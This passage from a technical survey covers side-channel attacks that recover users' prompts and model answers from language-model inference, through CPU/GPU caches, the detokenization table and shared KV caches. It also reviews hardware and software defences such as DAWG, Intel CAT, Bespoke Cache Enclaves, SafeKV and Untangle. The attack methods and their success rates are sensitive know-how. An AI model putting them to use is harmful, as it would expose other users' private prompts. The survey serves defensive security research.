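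To reconstruct an answer, the attacker must know which experts ran for each token. Flush+Reload cannot show this, because a single expert is larger than the cache and only traces of the last one remain. The attack instead made the operating system move one page of each expert out of main memory, then used access times to detect which pages had returned. This recovered 92.8% of the answer's tokens. On the GPU, the attack used the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent address translations, and recovered 82.5%. It measured prompt workloads on the GPU with NVIDIA's performance counters.

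Only the occupancy measurements on the CPU use the processor's data and instruction caches, so redesigning those caches would not stop the other three methods. However, both methods for reconstructing answers require the attacker to share the model's memory pages or library, and the performance counters must be open to ordinary users. When three other programs were running the same model, the share of experts correctly identified fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU.

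The attacker also has to study the model in advance. Preparing to recognise illnesses took about an hour of computing, while preparing to reconstruct answers took between 54 and 193 hours. A profile built on medical questions recovered 91.5% of the tokens in medical answers, but only 67.8% in answers on general topics.

How much leaks depends heavily on the model's design. TinyMixtral has only four experts per layer, and the attack identified the illness from its workloads in 9.5% of short, unstructured prompts. *MoEcho* suggests using more general experts, running experts in random order, or blocking access to the performance counters and the paging function. General experts may make the model worse at specialised tasks, and random ordering may slow it down.

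### The table that turns numbers into text

Attacks on embeddings require shared model data, and *MoEcho* works only on a particular kind of model. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) looked for a leak that would affect almost any language model running on a personal computer. They targeted the decode table because every model needs one.

The table is in the victim's private memory, but the code that reads it usually belongs to a shared library. The attacker uses Flush+Reload on this code to detect when the model is about to convert a token. In a test with 1.2 million conversions, this detected 97.7% of them with no false positives. The attacker then uses Prime+Probe on the core's L1 cache to see which cache sets the lookup accesses.

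Each trace is weak evidence of a token's identity. The L1 cache has 64 sets, so about 500 tokens share each set in a vocabulary of 32,000, and about 2,000 do in a vocabulary of 128,000. Even an attacker who always identified the right set would learn only 6 bits about each token, while singling out one token in 32,000 takes about 15. The measurements are also noisy, because data in the L1 cache arrives only a few cycles sooner than data from the next level. When the researchers tried to identify tokens from single traces, they were right less than 1% of the time.

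The traces still yield text because language is predictable and the errors are consistent. While the server keeps running, the decode table stays in the same place, so a given token always leaves a similar trace. Weiss and colleagues sorted tokens with similar traces into 64 groups and gave each group a symbol. An answer becomes a string of symbols, each of which could stand for hundreds of tokens. Three symbols with 500 possibilities each allow 125 million combinations, but very few make sense as a phrase. The researchers trained a language model to find the likely text, using each recovered passage as context for the next.

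They tested the method on an 8th-generation Intel laptop and an 11th-generation Intel desktop, with two software libraries. Another language model judged whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the original or, for code, did the same job. The ranges below cover both computers and both libraries. An opening is the first 32 tokens of an answer.

| Type of text | Phi-3-mini, opening | Phi-3-mini, full answer | Llama-3, opening | Llama-3, full answer |
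|---|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation | 55–62% | 84–87% | 26–45% | 57–75% |
| Medical advice | 64–85% | 90–93% | 34–52% | 60–81% |
| Program code | 85–90% | 88–96% | 50–82% | 49–87% |

Llama-3 was harder to attack because its vocabulary is four times as large, so more tokens share each cache set. Medical advice and code were generally easier to attack than conversation, probably because they use a narrower range of words.

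These figures need some caution because a language model fills gaps with plausible words, so a wrong reconstruction can read as smoothly as a right one, and the judging was sometimes lenient. In one published example, the original sentence was about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome, and the reconstruction was about cyanobacteria and fungi. The judge counted it as a success, presumably because both sentences went on to discuss shared symptoms such as fatigue and sleep problems. By a stricter measure of similar meaning, up to 58% of full conversational answers were close matches.

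The tests were also controlled, in that the researchers recorded traces for each token separately and matched them to existing texts. When they attacked OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, while it answered prompts with Phi-3-mini, they recovered the meaning of 30.1% of openings, against 61.6% in the comparable controlled test. They attribute the drop to irregular timing and to traces that did not line up exactly with the tokens.

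Newer hardware also made the attack harder. In controlled tests on a 13th-generation Intel chip, the success rate for openings was 38.4% with Phi-3-mini and 32.0% with Llama-3. Modern processors load data early when they predict a program will need it, and these extra loads obscure the signal. An attack on a live agent running on a recent computer would face both difficulties, so its success rate could be lower still.

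Weiss and colleagues argue that their attack applies more widely than attacks on embeddings, since a model that fits in GPU memory can have its embedding table there too. Some software does this, but *I Know What You Said* found embeddings on the CPU in most of the frameworks it tested. The new attack is also demanding, because the attacker must run on the same core as the model, at the same time, using simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one core run two programs at once. The attacker must also be able to send the model prompts, to learn which traces belong to which tokens. Local model servers often accept prompts from any program on the computer. Learning the traces took about 6 minutes with 250 specially chosen prompts, or 3 hours with 7,650 ordinary ones.

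Turning off SMT blocks the attack but reduces performance by 25% to 35%. Software could also shuffle the decode table while it runs, or restart the model regularly, so that the attacker's knowledge of the layout would be out of date. The attacker could then learn the new layout, so these measures would only make the attack harder. Weiss and colleagues also discuss partitioned and randomized caches, which would weaken the signal but are generally not enabled on consumer computers.

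### The key-value cache

Another leak in language-model services involves a different kind of cache. For each token in a conversation, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it needs again for every later token. The serving software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them. This cache is a data structure in ordinary memory or GPU memory, and software decides what goes into it and who can use it.

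If two prompts begin with the same tokens, their keys and values for that beginning are identical. Many services therefore reuse keys and values from earlier requests, even those of other users, so that replies start sooner. An attacker can send a guess at the beginning of someone else's prompt and time the response. A quick reply suggests that another user has already sent the same words. By extending the guess one token at a time, the attacker can reconstruct the prompt.

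Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a prompt-recovery attack called PromptPeek in *I Know What You Asked*. According to *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), PromptPeek succeeded 99% of the time when recovering a user's input, 98% for a prompt template and 95% for a whole prompt. It needed 148 to 306 requests per token, so a 50-token prompt would take roughly 7,400 to 15,300 requests. The same paper reports that the attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) succeeded 89% of the time with about 113 requests per token.

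Rate limits can make so many requests impractical, but attackers are learning to guess more efficiently. In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies understate the risk because their attacks needed too many requests, and they use reinforcement learning to train a model to guess better. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) extends the attack to systems that look up documents and reuse stored results from the middle of a prompt as well as the beginning.

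No processor cache design can stop these attacks. The delay depends on whether the service had to recompute the keys and values, so it would remain measurable even if every user had a separate processor cache. The attacker does not need to share a chip with the victim, or even run code in the same data centre. To prevent the attacks, the service has to change what it reuses or hide the time saved by reuse.

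Slowing down the quick replies would hide the time saved, but it would also remove most of the benefit of the KV cache. The more direct solution is to give each user a separate KV cache, which Chu and colleagues report that OpenAI and DeepSeek do. In their measurements, separation increased the wait for the first token by 2% to 9% with Llama-2-13B and by 8% to 39% with Llama-2-70B. The added delay comes from recomputing text that many users share, such as standard instructions.

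The SafeKV system shares only the parts of the KV cache that appear harmless. It treats each new block as private, then checks the text in the background for personal information. Simple rules catch obvious cases such as email addresses, and a small language model examines the rest. Fewer than 8% of requests need a further check by the main model. SafeKV shares blocks that pass with other users. It also monitors how users access shared blocks and makes a block private again if the pattern looks like an attack.

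Chu and colleagues tested SafeKV on a server with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs. In long conversations, full separation increased the wait for the first token by 50.4% with Qwen3-235B and by 118% with DeepSeek-R1, compared with unrestricted sharing. SafeKV reduced these increases to 11.7% and 34.3%. Across their workloads, it processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as full separation. The difference was small for short, unrelated requests, which share few tokens.

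SafeKV gives weaker protection than full separation because it depends on identifying private content correctly. On average, it prevented the attacker from telling stored prompts from new ones in more than 94% of test periods. The small language model's accuracy fell to about 50% on longer prompts where the sensitive meaning depended on context. DeepSeek-R1 was right more than 90% of the time on such prompts, but it is given only the cases the small model classifies with low confidence.

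The monitoring is meant to limit the damage from such mistakes, but Chu and colleagues describe its trigger inconsistently. In one place, SafeKV reacts when unusually many different users access a block that previously had few, which an attacker with a single account might avoid. In another, it reacts when a few users access a block unusually often, which an attacker with many accounts might avoid. A service that handles medical or financial text could reasonably keep every user's KV cache separate and accept the slower replies.

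## DAWG: dividing the cache by ways

Giving each user a separate KV cache stops users from timing one another's stored results. DAWG (Dynamically Allocated Way Guard) applies the same idea to the processor's own caches. Kiriansky, Lebedev and colleagues (2018) proposed it as a small hardware change that would block a broad class of attacks, including Spectre, which makes a processor briefly run code it should not run and then reads the traces left in the cache. Ramkrishnan and colleagues still use DAWG as their standard example of strict partitioning.

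### Ways, not sets

DAWG divides the ways, or slots, in every cache set among security domains. Each domain can use all the sets, but only some of the ways in each.

The 2 MB cache from the earlier example has 2,048 sets of 16 ways. If four domains get four ways each, every domain has 4 × 2,048 × 64 bytes, or 512 KB. With sixteen domains, each gets one way, or 128 KB. Line number 15,625 still maps to set 1,289, whichever domain reads it.

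Having few ways also causes misses beyond those due to lost capacity. Addresses 128 KB apart map to the same set, and a domain with one way can keep only one of them at a time. A program in that domain that alternates between two such addresses will miss on every read, even if the rest of its 128 KB is empty.

Set partitioning would instead give each of the four domains 512 sets with all 16 ways, which is also 512 KB. An operating system can do this on existing processors through page colouring, choosing each program's physical pages so that they map to particular sets. In the 2 MB cache, the physical page number determines 5 of the 11 set bits, so the operating system can allocate 32 separate groups of sets.

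Kiriansky and colleagues object that page colouring ties cache space to memory. A domain with an eighth of the cache must also take an eighth of the physical memory, and changing its share means moving data in memory. Page colouring also fails with 2 MB pages, which virtual machines need for speed. *MI6* (2018), which describes a processor for secure enclaves, uses set partitioning anyway because it needs no new hardware, but notes that DAWG could replace it.

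### Why Intel's partitioning still leaks

Many Intel processors can already divide a cache by ways with Cache Allocation Technology (CAT). Intel's *Introduction to Cache Allocation Technology* (2016) presents it as a remedy for "noisy neighbours", programs that take so much of the LLC that more important ones slow down. The operating system or hypervisor sorts programs into classes and gives each class a mask that marks its part of the cache. With a 20-bit mask, each bit represents 5% of the capacity.

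CAT limits only where a program may place new lines. Intel's specification (2023), last revised in December 2025, still defines it as control over the space that a class "may fill". When a program reads, the cache checks every way and returns the line from whichever way holds it. This helps performance, because programs that share a library need only one cached copy.

The Linux kernel documentation's *User Interface for Resource Control feature (resctrl)* describes a feature that depends on such hits. The system loads data into a part of the cache that no program can fill, and programs then read it from there. The documentation also warns that moving a program to a smaller share does not evict its old lines, so the program can keep using them.

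Sprabery, Bobba and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Novel Scheduling Framework Leveraging Hardware Cache Partitioning* that restricting where new lines can be placed stops Prime+Probe between cores. A victim in one partition cannot evict an attacker's lines from another. But Flush+Reload still works on shared memory, because the attacker's flushes and hits both reach lines in the victim's partition.

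Sprabery and colleagues closed this gap in software by giving each customer separate copies of shared files, turning off the merging of identical memory pages, and clearing cached data when a core switched between customers. CAT can therefore be part of a defence if the operating system removes the shared memory, but the domains still share replacement state, which software cannot separate.

### Leakage through the replacement state

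For each set, a cache keeps a few bits that record how recently the program used each way, and it uses them to decide which line to evict next. These bits change on hits as well as misses.

Tree-PLRU, a common replacement policy, approximates evicting the line unused for longest. It uses a binary tree whose leaves are the ways. Each branching point has one bit pointing to the half used less recently. On a miss, the cache follows the bits down from the top and evicts the line it reaches. On every access, it sets the bits along the path to point away from the way just used.

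Suppose an attacker owns ways 0, 1 and 2 of a four-way set, and the victim owns way 3. The attacker has lines A, B and C in its ways and reads A last, so the top bit points to the right half, ways 2 and 3. If the victim does nothing, the attacker's next new line goes to the right half, where the attacker may fill only way 2, so it evicts C.

If the victim reads its own line in way 3, the top bit flips to point to the left half, and the new line evicts B. The attacker then times a read of C. A fast read shows that the victim used the set, although neither program has touched the other's lines.

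Kiriansky and colleagues work through a similar example on paper. Xiong and Szefer (2019) measured the leak from least-recently-used (LRU) state on Intel and AMD processors in *Leaking Information Through Cache LRU States*. One program sent bits to another through a single set of the L1 data cache by reading or not reading a line already there. When both ran on one core at the same time, the rate was about 500,000 bits per second on Intel chips and 20,000 on AMD. When they took turns on the core, the rates fell to about 2 bits and 0.2 bits per second, and the method worked only with shared memory.

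These rates come from two cooperating programs, and a real victim would leak less. The experiments used the L1 cache, not an LLC divided with CAT. Replacement bits in the LLC change only when a program misses in its private caches, so an attacker would see fewer of the victim's accesses. *MI6* also lists shared replacement state as a weakness of CAT, but none of these three works measures how much that state leaks in an LLC divided with CAT.

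Xiong and Szefer showed that the replacement-state leak can break a secure cache. The partition-locked cache lets a program lock sensitive lines so that no one can evict them. In simulation, a receiver could still detect reads of a locked line, because those reads changed the order in which the cache evicted other lines. Locking the replacement bits as well stopped the leak. DAWG was the only design Xiong and Szefer knew of that separated these bits between domains.

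A cache that evicts lines at random has no such bits to leak. In Xiong and Szefer's simulations, random eviction in the L1 data cache changed overall performance by less than 2%. However, random eviction does not hide the cache hits that make Flush+Reload possible.

### How DAWG handles a memory access

DAWG builds on CAT's design and adds the separation that CAT lacks. Each hardware thread (one of the programs a core can run at once) has a register that holds the identifier of its current domain, and the processor attaches this identifier to every memory access. Each cache has a table with two masks for every domain, and each mask has one bit per way. The hit mask marks the ways where the domain can find lines, and the fill mask marks the ways where it can place them. The two masks are normally the same.

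Suppose that four domains share the 2 MB cache, and domain 0 owns ways 0 to 3. When it reads byte 1,000,010, which has tag 7 and belongs in set 1,289, the cache does the following:

1. It compares tag 7 with all 16 tags in the set, as an ordinary cache would.
2. It ignores any match outside the hit mask. The read is a hit only if some way *i* has both hitmask[*i*] = 1 and tag[*i*] = 7. If the line is in way 9, which belongs to another domain, domain 0 gets a miss.
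3. On a miss, it gets the line from memory and places it in one of ways 0 to 3, as the fill mask requires.
4. It updates only the replacement bits that belong to domain 0.

Flush instructions follow the same rule, so a program can flush only the copies in its own ways.

DAWG adds little hardware, only 24 bits for each hardware thread and up to 256 bits for each cache. The hit mask adds one logic gate to the path of every access. Kiriansky and colleagues expect chip designers to absorb the delay without lowering the clock speed, but they did not build the circuit to test this.

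The processor must not execute speculatively past an instruction that changes a mask or a domain identifier. Otherwise, an attack like Spectre could briefly switch off the protection and read another domain's lines.

### Separating the replacement bits

For Tree-PLRU, DAWG lets a domain use the bit at a branching point only if the domain owns every way below it. At other branching points, the hardware uses a fixed direction that leads to the domain's own ways, and the domain's accesses leave the stored bit unchanged.

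A 16-way set has 15 of these bits. If each of four domains owns a whole branch of four ways, each has exclusive use of the 3 bits inside its branch. No domain reads or changes the remaining 3 bits at the top of the tree, which would otherwise record which domain had been active recently.

In the four-way example, the attacker owns three ways, which lie on both sides of the top bit, and the victim owns the fourth. DAWG would fix the top bit's direction for the attacker, so the victim's reads could no longer change it. The attacker would then always evict from the same side and make poor use of its ways on the other side. Tree-PLRU therefore works best when each domain owns a whole branch.

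Other replacement policies are easier to divide. NRU ("not recently used") keeps one bit per way, so the hardware only has to hide the bits of ways that belong to other domains and keep a default victim way for each domain, which it evicts when the bits identify no candidate.

### When two domains read the same line

DAWG lets each domain have its own copy of a line, as long as the domains only read it, whereas an ordinary cache never holds two copies of the same line. If domain 1 reads a library line that domain 0 has already cached, it misses and loads a second copy from memory into its own ways. The time domain 1's read takes therefore doesn't depend on whether domain 0 has used the line.

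DAWG should block Flush+Reload on a language model's embedding table if the attacker and the model are in different domains. The two programs could still share one copy of the model in main memory, whereas the software remedy requires loading separate copies.

DAWG supports copy-on-write, which operating systems often use to let programs share a page until one of them writes to it. On the first write, the operating system makes a private copy for the writer, reading the original through the original domain's ways and writing the copy through the writer's ways. Two domains cannot share a page that both can write to, which is a serious limit for some software.

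Old copies of a shared line can stay in several domains' ways after the programs release the memory. The operating system must remove them all before reusing the page, so DAWG gives it an operation that invalidates a line in every domain.

### System calls and moving ways

The kernel, the core of the operating system, can have its own domain, which protects it from the programs it serves. But when a program calls the kernel to send data, the kernel has to copy that data from the program's memory, and the latest version may exist only in the program's cache ways.

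DAWG solves this by giving each hardware thread three domain identifiers, one each for fetching instructions, loading data and storing data. When the kernel copies data from a program, it sets the load identifier to the program's domain and keeps the other two set to its own. When it copies data back, it sets the store identifier to the program's domain instead.

Linux does such copying in a handful of routines, which are already marked in the code because an existing safety feature stops the kernel from touching program memory anywhere else. Kiriansky and colleagues add the switch to these marked sections and forbid indirect jumps and unsafe branches there. They accept that new attacks might require changes to these sections, but think this is manageable because the sections are few and short.

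The system can also move ways between domains as their needs change. To take a way from one domain and give it to another, the operating system does the following:

1. It removes the way from the old owner's fill mask, so no new lines enter.
2. It goes through every set and flushes the line in that way, which means 2,048 lines in the 2 MB cache. The old owner can still read lines that the system has not yet flushed.
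3. It removes the way from the old owner's hit mask.
4. It resets the replacement bits and adds the way to both of the new owner's masks.

When a cache way passes from one domain to another, DAWG, unlike CAT, leaves nothing from the previous owner in it. Kiriansky and colleagues do not settle how the system should choose each domain's share of the cache, a decision that can leak information. The number of ways also limits how many domains can run at once.

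### The isolation argument

Kiriansky and colleagues argue that a program's hits and misses do not depend on what programs in other domains do. The argument needs four premises:

- **A domain gets hits only in its own ways.** The hit mask ensures this.
- **Other domains' accesses cannot add lines to those ways or remove them.** The fill mask and the restriction on flushes ensure this. DAWG also labels the messages that keep caches consistent with one another, so that they act only within the sender's domain.
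- **Other domains' accesses do not affect which of its lines the cache evicts next.** This follows from separating the replacement bits.
- **The operating system gives each way to only one domain and clears it before passing it on.** This depends on software, so a mistake in the operating system could break the isolation.

Suppose a program runs twice with the same inputs but different neighbours, and its ways hold the same lines and replacement bits at the start of each run. Its first access then hits in both runs or misses in both, and leaves its ways in the same state. The same is true of the second access and every later one. The program therefore can't learn anything about its neighbours from its pattern of hits and misses.

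If the premises hold, all three kinds of observation described earlier fail. With Prime+Probe, the attacker finds its lines as it left them. With Flush+Reload, it flushes and reloads only its own copy. With an occupancy measurement, it learns only how much of its own share it has filled.

The premises have exceptions. When the operating system reclaims a shared page, it deliberately removes lines from several domains. Trusted software, such as a hypervisor, may also have access to the ways of the domains it manages. Kiriansky and colleagues argue from the design that DAWG isolates domains, but they did not test this by attacking a simulated DAWG cache.

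### What the argument leaves out

The argument covers whether an access hits or misses, but not how long it takes. A read from memory still takes longer if another domain is using the memory heavily. Kiriansky and colleagues exclude this effect from their claim, along with competition for cache slices, cache banks, the network between cores, and the arithmetic units inside a core.

Attackers can exploit the network between cores. *Lord of the Ring(s)* reports practical attacks on the ring that connects the parts of some processors, and *Volcano* exploits the mesh used in others. *Time Protection* (2018), a study of how operating systems can prevent timing leaks, explains that a system can flush or partition hardware that stores data, but a connection leaks through its limited bandwidth. To prevent this, the system would instead have to give each domain its own time slots or a strictly enforced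 share of the bandwidth.

DAWG also does not protect branch predictors or the TLB, which *MoEcho* exploited on a GPU. Both structures hold data, and Kiriansky and colleagues believe similar partitioning would work for them.

Leaks inside a single domain are harder to prevent. Suppose a program makes a request that causes the kernel to load a line whose address depends on a secret. The program then times a second request, which makes the kernel read a line the program chooses. A quick reply suggests that the first request had already loaded that line, which reveals the secret. Both requests use only the kernel's own ways, so DAWG does not block the leak.

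The same attack could work over a network against a machine that only the victim uses. It also resembles the KV cache attacks. DAWG treats an inference process that serves many customers as a single domain, so it does not separate one customer's data from another's.

Kiriansky and colleagues suggest making every request take as long as the slowest one, or clearing the domain's cached data between requests. DAWG can reduce the slowdown from clearing because the operating system can leave some ways in the hit mask but remove them from the fill mask. Frequently used data then stays in those ways, and requests cannot change which lines the ways hold.

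Domains that communicate on purpose also reveal something about their activity. For instance, when the kernel copies a program's data, the kernel's accesses leave traces in the program's ways. Kiriansky and colleagues consider this harmless because the traces show only the bulk copying that the program asked for.

### The measured slowdowns

Kiriansky and colleagues simulated an eight-core processor with a 16 MB LLC made of eight slices, each with the same size and number of ways as the cache in the worked example. They compared DAWG with an ordinary shared cache and with CAT, running parallel programs from PARSEC, a standard test suite, and programs that analyse networks such as links between web pages. The table shows the slowdown compared with a program that has the whole cache.

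| Workload | Share of the cache | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| PARSEC programs | 8 of 16 LLC ways | at most 2% |
| PARSEC programs | 2 of 16 LLC ways and 2 of 8 L2 ways | mostly 4–7%, up to 12% |
| Network analysis, about 1 million nodes | 8 of 16 LLC ways | 1–4% for three programs, up to 15% for two others |
| PageRank, about 131,000 nodes | 15 of 16 LLC ways | 30% |

The slowdown can depend sharply on the size of the data. Losing a single way slowed PageRank, which ranks the nodes of a network by their links, by 30% when its data only just fitted in the cache. The same loss made no difference with half as many nodes, because the data still fitted easily, or with twice as many, because the data was already too large for the full cache. The 15% figure is for the largest networks, so it is not necessarily the worst case.

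DAWG performed almost exactly like CAT when domains shared no data. Kiriansky and colleagues describe this lack of sharing in their conference slides as typical of virtual machines in a public cloud, which share neither memory pages nor cores. Copying data during system calls was also no slower than in an ordinary cache.

If domains read the same data, DAWG has to store it more than once. To estimate the slowdown, the researchers ran two copies of each network program on a real Intel Haswell processor, first with one shared network and then with a separate network for each copy. Running times were similar for most network sizes, up to about 8 million nodes. These programs read the shared data in long sequential passes and gain little from keeping it in the cache. Programs that repeatedly use the same shared data could slow down more, and the researchers did not test the effect of duplicating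 shared program code.

Ramkrishnan and colleagues found larger losses when they simulated DAWG with eight domains. They ran 20 programs from SPEC CPU2017, another standard suite, one at a time. On average, the programs completed about 20% fewer instructions per clock cycle than with the whole cache. Eleven programs lost less than 1%, but a compiler lost 53% and a program that processes XML documents lost 60%. Before partitioning, 92% of the compiler's LLC reads were hits, compared with only 6.6% afterwards.

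A program running alone on an ordinary cache has the whole cache to itself, so these tests are the worst case for partitioning. When Ramkrishnan and colleagues ran eight programs at once, DAWG was about 2% slower than a shared cache for one mix of programs and about 4% faster for another. Partitioning can improve performance when programs run together because they no longer evict each other's data.

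Neither study tested neural-network inference. Matrix libraries use block sizes suited to the cache, so a service limited to a few ways might need smaller blocks to avoid a large slowdown.

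## What partitioning costs in domains, capacity and shared data

DAWG gives each domain at least one way, so a 16-way cache can hold at most 16 domains. To admit another, the system has to flush the ways of a domain that isn't running and reassign them. LLCs typically have only 16 to 32 ways, but Saileshwar and colleagues point out that server processors can have 64 to 128 cores and that Chrome can start 50 to 100 processes to keep web pages apart.

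Partitioning a cache by ways also makes each share large. In a 32 MB cache with 16 ways, each way holds 2 MB, while the lookup tables of an AES program need 8 KB. Partitioning by sets allows many more domains and much smaller shares.

### Page colouring

Page colouring partitions the cache in software by having the operating system choose which physical pages to allocate. A 32 MB cache with 16 ways has 32,768 sets, and each 4 KB page maps to 64 of them. Pages therefore fall into 512 groups, called colours, and each colour covers 64 KB of the cache.

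Page colouring ties cache space to memory, so it can't serve programs well when they need a lot of one but little of the other. A program that analyses a huge graph needs a lot of memory but gains little from the cache, and an encryption program benefits from the cache but needs little memory.

The MI6 processor keeps this tie but allows large pages by dividing both memory and the cache into 64 contiguous regions and matching each memory region to one cache region. This reduces the maximum number of domains to 64. It can also waste cache space because operating systems tend to allocate neighbouring pages, so a program's most frequently used data may end up in one region even if the program has several.

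### Bespoke Cache Enclaves

Bespoke Cache Enclaves (BCE), a design by Saileshwar and colleagues, changes how the hardware computes the set number so that cache space can be allocated separately from memory. It divides the same 32 MB cache into 512 clusters of 64 sets. The operating system can give a domain any number of clusters, anywhere in the cache, so up to 512 domains can have a cluster each.

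On each access, the hardware does the following:

1. It uses the lowest 6 bits of the line number to choose one of the 64 positions in a cluster.
2. It hashes the address to choose one of the domain's clusters, which it numbers from 0.
3. It looks up where that cluster is in the cache.

Suppose a domain owns three clusters, at positions 17, 203 and 40. Line number 15,625 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 64. If the hash chooses the domain's cluster 1, at position 203, the line goes to set 203 × 64 + 9 = 13,001. No other domain's table entries point to position 203, so no other domain can reach that set.

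Choosing evenly among three clusters is hard to do quickly. Two address bits give a number from 0 to 3, but the clusters are numbered only 0 to 2. Dividing the address by three and taking the remainder would spread lines evenly, but it takes tens of cycles in hardware. Flipping both bits when the number is 3 is fast, but it turns 3 into 0, so half of all lines go to cluster 0.

If the original bits give an invalid number, BCE instead takes the first valid result from five fixed hash functions, and flips the bits only if all five fail. The busiest cluster then receives at most 0.3% more lines than the average. The calculation takes the same time for every domain, because a delay that depended on other domains' clusters would be a new timing leak.

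The tables and hash functions need 2 KB of storage. Each tag also grows by 9 bits, because the set number no longer determines that part of the address. Together, these add less than 2% to the LLC's storage.

Saileshwar and colleagues simulated 56 workloads on 16 cores with equal shares of the cache. Compared with an unpartitioned cache, the average slowdown was 1.3% for BCE, 2.2% for DAWG and 0.4% for page colouring. BCE was slower than page colouring mainly because its index calculation adds three cycles to each LLC access. DAWG gave each core only one way, which caused more misses. Its worst slowdown was 8%, compared with 2.5% for BCE.

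Small clusters help most when programs have different needs. In one test, an ocean-modelling program ran beside 15 copies of PageRank, which gain little from the cache. DAWG gave every program 2 MB. BCE could cut each PageRank copy to 0.5 MB and give the ocean model the remaining 24.5 MB. The ocean model then ran up to 40% faster, while PageRank's speed changed by less than 2%.

The simulations never used more than 16 domains, so they don't show how programs would perform with hundreds. With 512 domains, each would have 64 KB of the LLC, a quarter the size of each core's private L2 cache in the simulation. BCE also covers only the LLC, so the system must still flush the private caches between domains or partition them by ways.

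### How resizing reveals demand

BCE leaves software to decide how much cache each domain gets, and equal shares can be a poor choice. *Citadel* (2023) reports that equal fixed shares of a 1 MB LLC slowed a cryptographic program in a secure enclave by 67.8%. Giving the enclave 256 KB, and some other regions as little as 1 KB, cut the slowdown to 0.08%. Changing the shares took about 500,000 cycles, nearly all of them spent flushing the cache.

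A system could adjust each program's share of the cache to its measured demand, but the size of the share would then reveal that demand. Suppose an inference service runs one of two networks, depending on the customer. The smaller network reuses about 1 MB of data, and the larger one about 4 MB. The service starts with 2 MB of cache. When it runs the larger network, the system expands its share to 4 MB by taking 2 MB from another program. That program's data no longer fits in its share, so its reads slow down. By timing them, it can detect that the larger network is running.

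The timing of a resize can also reveal which network is running. If both networks need 4 MB but one takes a millisecond longer to start using it, the neighbour can distinguish them by when its own share shrinks. *TPPD* (2022) notes that two cooperating programs could also use resizing to send messages.

One solution is to let only some programs influence the shares. *SecDCP* (Wang, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2016) divides the LLC by ways between confidential and public programs, and adjusts the split according to the public programs' demand alone. If the inference service is confidential and its neighbour is public, the neighbour's share no longer changes when the service switches neural networks. The service can still learn about the neighbour's demand, which the design permits.

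Under SecDCP, a confidential program can't get more cache space when it needs it. *HybCache* (2019) notes that SecDCP may perform worse than fixed shares. SecDCP also doesn't suit a public cloud, where every customer wants confidentiality from all the others.

### Untangle's limit on the leak

*Untangle* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) considers domains that distrust each other equally. It lets resizing leak a little information, calculates an upper limit on the leakage, and stops resizing when the total reaches a budget set by the victim. After that, resizing leaks nothing more, but the program may run more slowly.

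Zhao and colleagues measure the leak as entropy in bits, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible history of resizes. Two equally likely histories therefore leak 1 bit. The simplest limit assumes that every size is equally likely at every check. With nine possible sizes, each check counts as log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Most programs are far more predictable, so this calculation overestimates their leakage and uses up the leakage budget too quickly.

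Untangle gets a lower limit by separating the sequence of sizes, *S*, from its timing, *T*:

total leak = H(*S*) + H(*T* given *S*)

Suppose a program is equally likely to expand its cache share and keep the larger share, or to keep its original share throughout. Which sequence occurs leaks 1 bit. If the expansion can happen at two equally likely times, but the other sequence has only one possible timing, the timing adds 1 bit half the time, or 0.5 bits on average, for a total of 1.5 bits.

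To keep the sequence of partition sizes from leaking secrets, Untangle checks demand after a fixed number of instructions instead of at fixed times. It measures demand by how many different lines the program used in its most recent memory instructions, a count that doesn't depend on how fast they ran. Developers or analysis tools mark the instructions that depend on secrets, and the hardware leaves these out of both counts. The sequence of sizes is then the same whatever the secret.

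The timing still leaks, because secrets can affect how long a program takes to reach each check. Zhao and colleagues bound this leak by calculating how fast a program could deliberately send messages, using the waits between resizes as a code. Four equally likely waits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 milliseconds carry 2 bits in an average of 2.5 milliseconds, or 800 bits per second. Eight equally likely waits of 1 to 8 milliseconds carry 3 bits in an average of 4.5 milliseconds, or 667 bits per second. Adding more waits eventually lowers the rate, so the rate has a maximum, and an ordinary program can't leak faster than that.

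Untangle reduces the maximum leakage by enforcing a minimum wait between checks of the partition size and delaying each resize by a random time. Other domains can't see a check that leaves the size unchanged, so several such checks in a row count as one long wait.

The Untangle paper simulates eight programs sharing a 16 MB LLC. In the four sets of programs it describes in detail, Untangle's leakage limit averaged 0.4 to 1.0 bits per check, compared with 3.2 bits for a conventional system that checked every millisecond. Both systems were 11% to 14% faster than fixed 2 MB shares, and slightly faster than an unpartitioned cache.

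An attacker can increase the leak by crowding the cache, which forces the victim to resize its partition at every check. In this worst case, the limit on the leak averaged 3.8 bits per check, compared with 3.2 for the conventional system. The victim would reach its leakage budget sooner and could then no longer resize, but it would not leak more than the budget allows.

Untangle works best for programs that spend most of their time on public data. In the simulations, each domain ran 10 million instructions of an ordinary program for every million of cryptography, and only the cryptography counted as secret. Untangle is less suited to an inference service with a secret architecture, because most of the service's memory accesses depend on that architecture. If developers marked all those accesses as secret, Untangle would ignore most of the service's demand and could not match its share of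 the cache to the network's needs. A service that ran for months would also exhaust any fixed leakage budget.

### When two domains write the same data

Neither DAWG nor BCE allows two domains to write to the same memory. Some software needs shared writable memory, for example to pass messages through a queue or to hold a lock, a value that shows whether a program is already using a resource.

When one domain writes to a line, any copy in another domain's ways becomes out of date. Processors normally use a coherence protocol to track copies and remove outdated ones, so that programs don't read old values.

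Suppose domains A and B each have a copy of a line that contains a lock, and A writes to its copy. If the cache keeps B's copy, B reads the old value and may take a lock that A already holds. If the cache removes B's copy, B's next read is slow, which reveals that A has written to the line. Keeping the line only in A's ways would avoid the second copy, but B would then have to bypass the cache whenever it accessed the line.

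An operating system using DAWG could put the shared pages in an extra domain that both programs can use, but the programs would then compete for the same cache ways. Ramkrishnan and colleagues simulated this arrangement and found that the attacker's reads took 49 cycles longer on average when the victim was active, about the same increase as in an ordinary cache.

### SCP: separate tags, shared data

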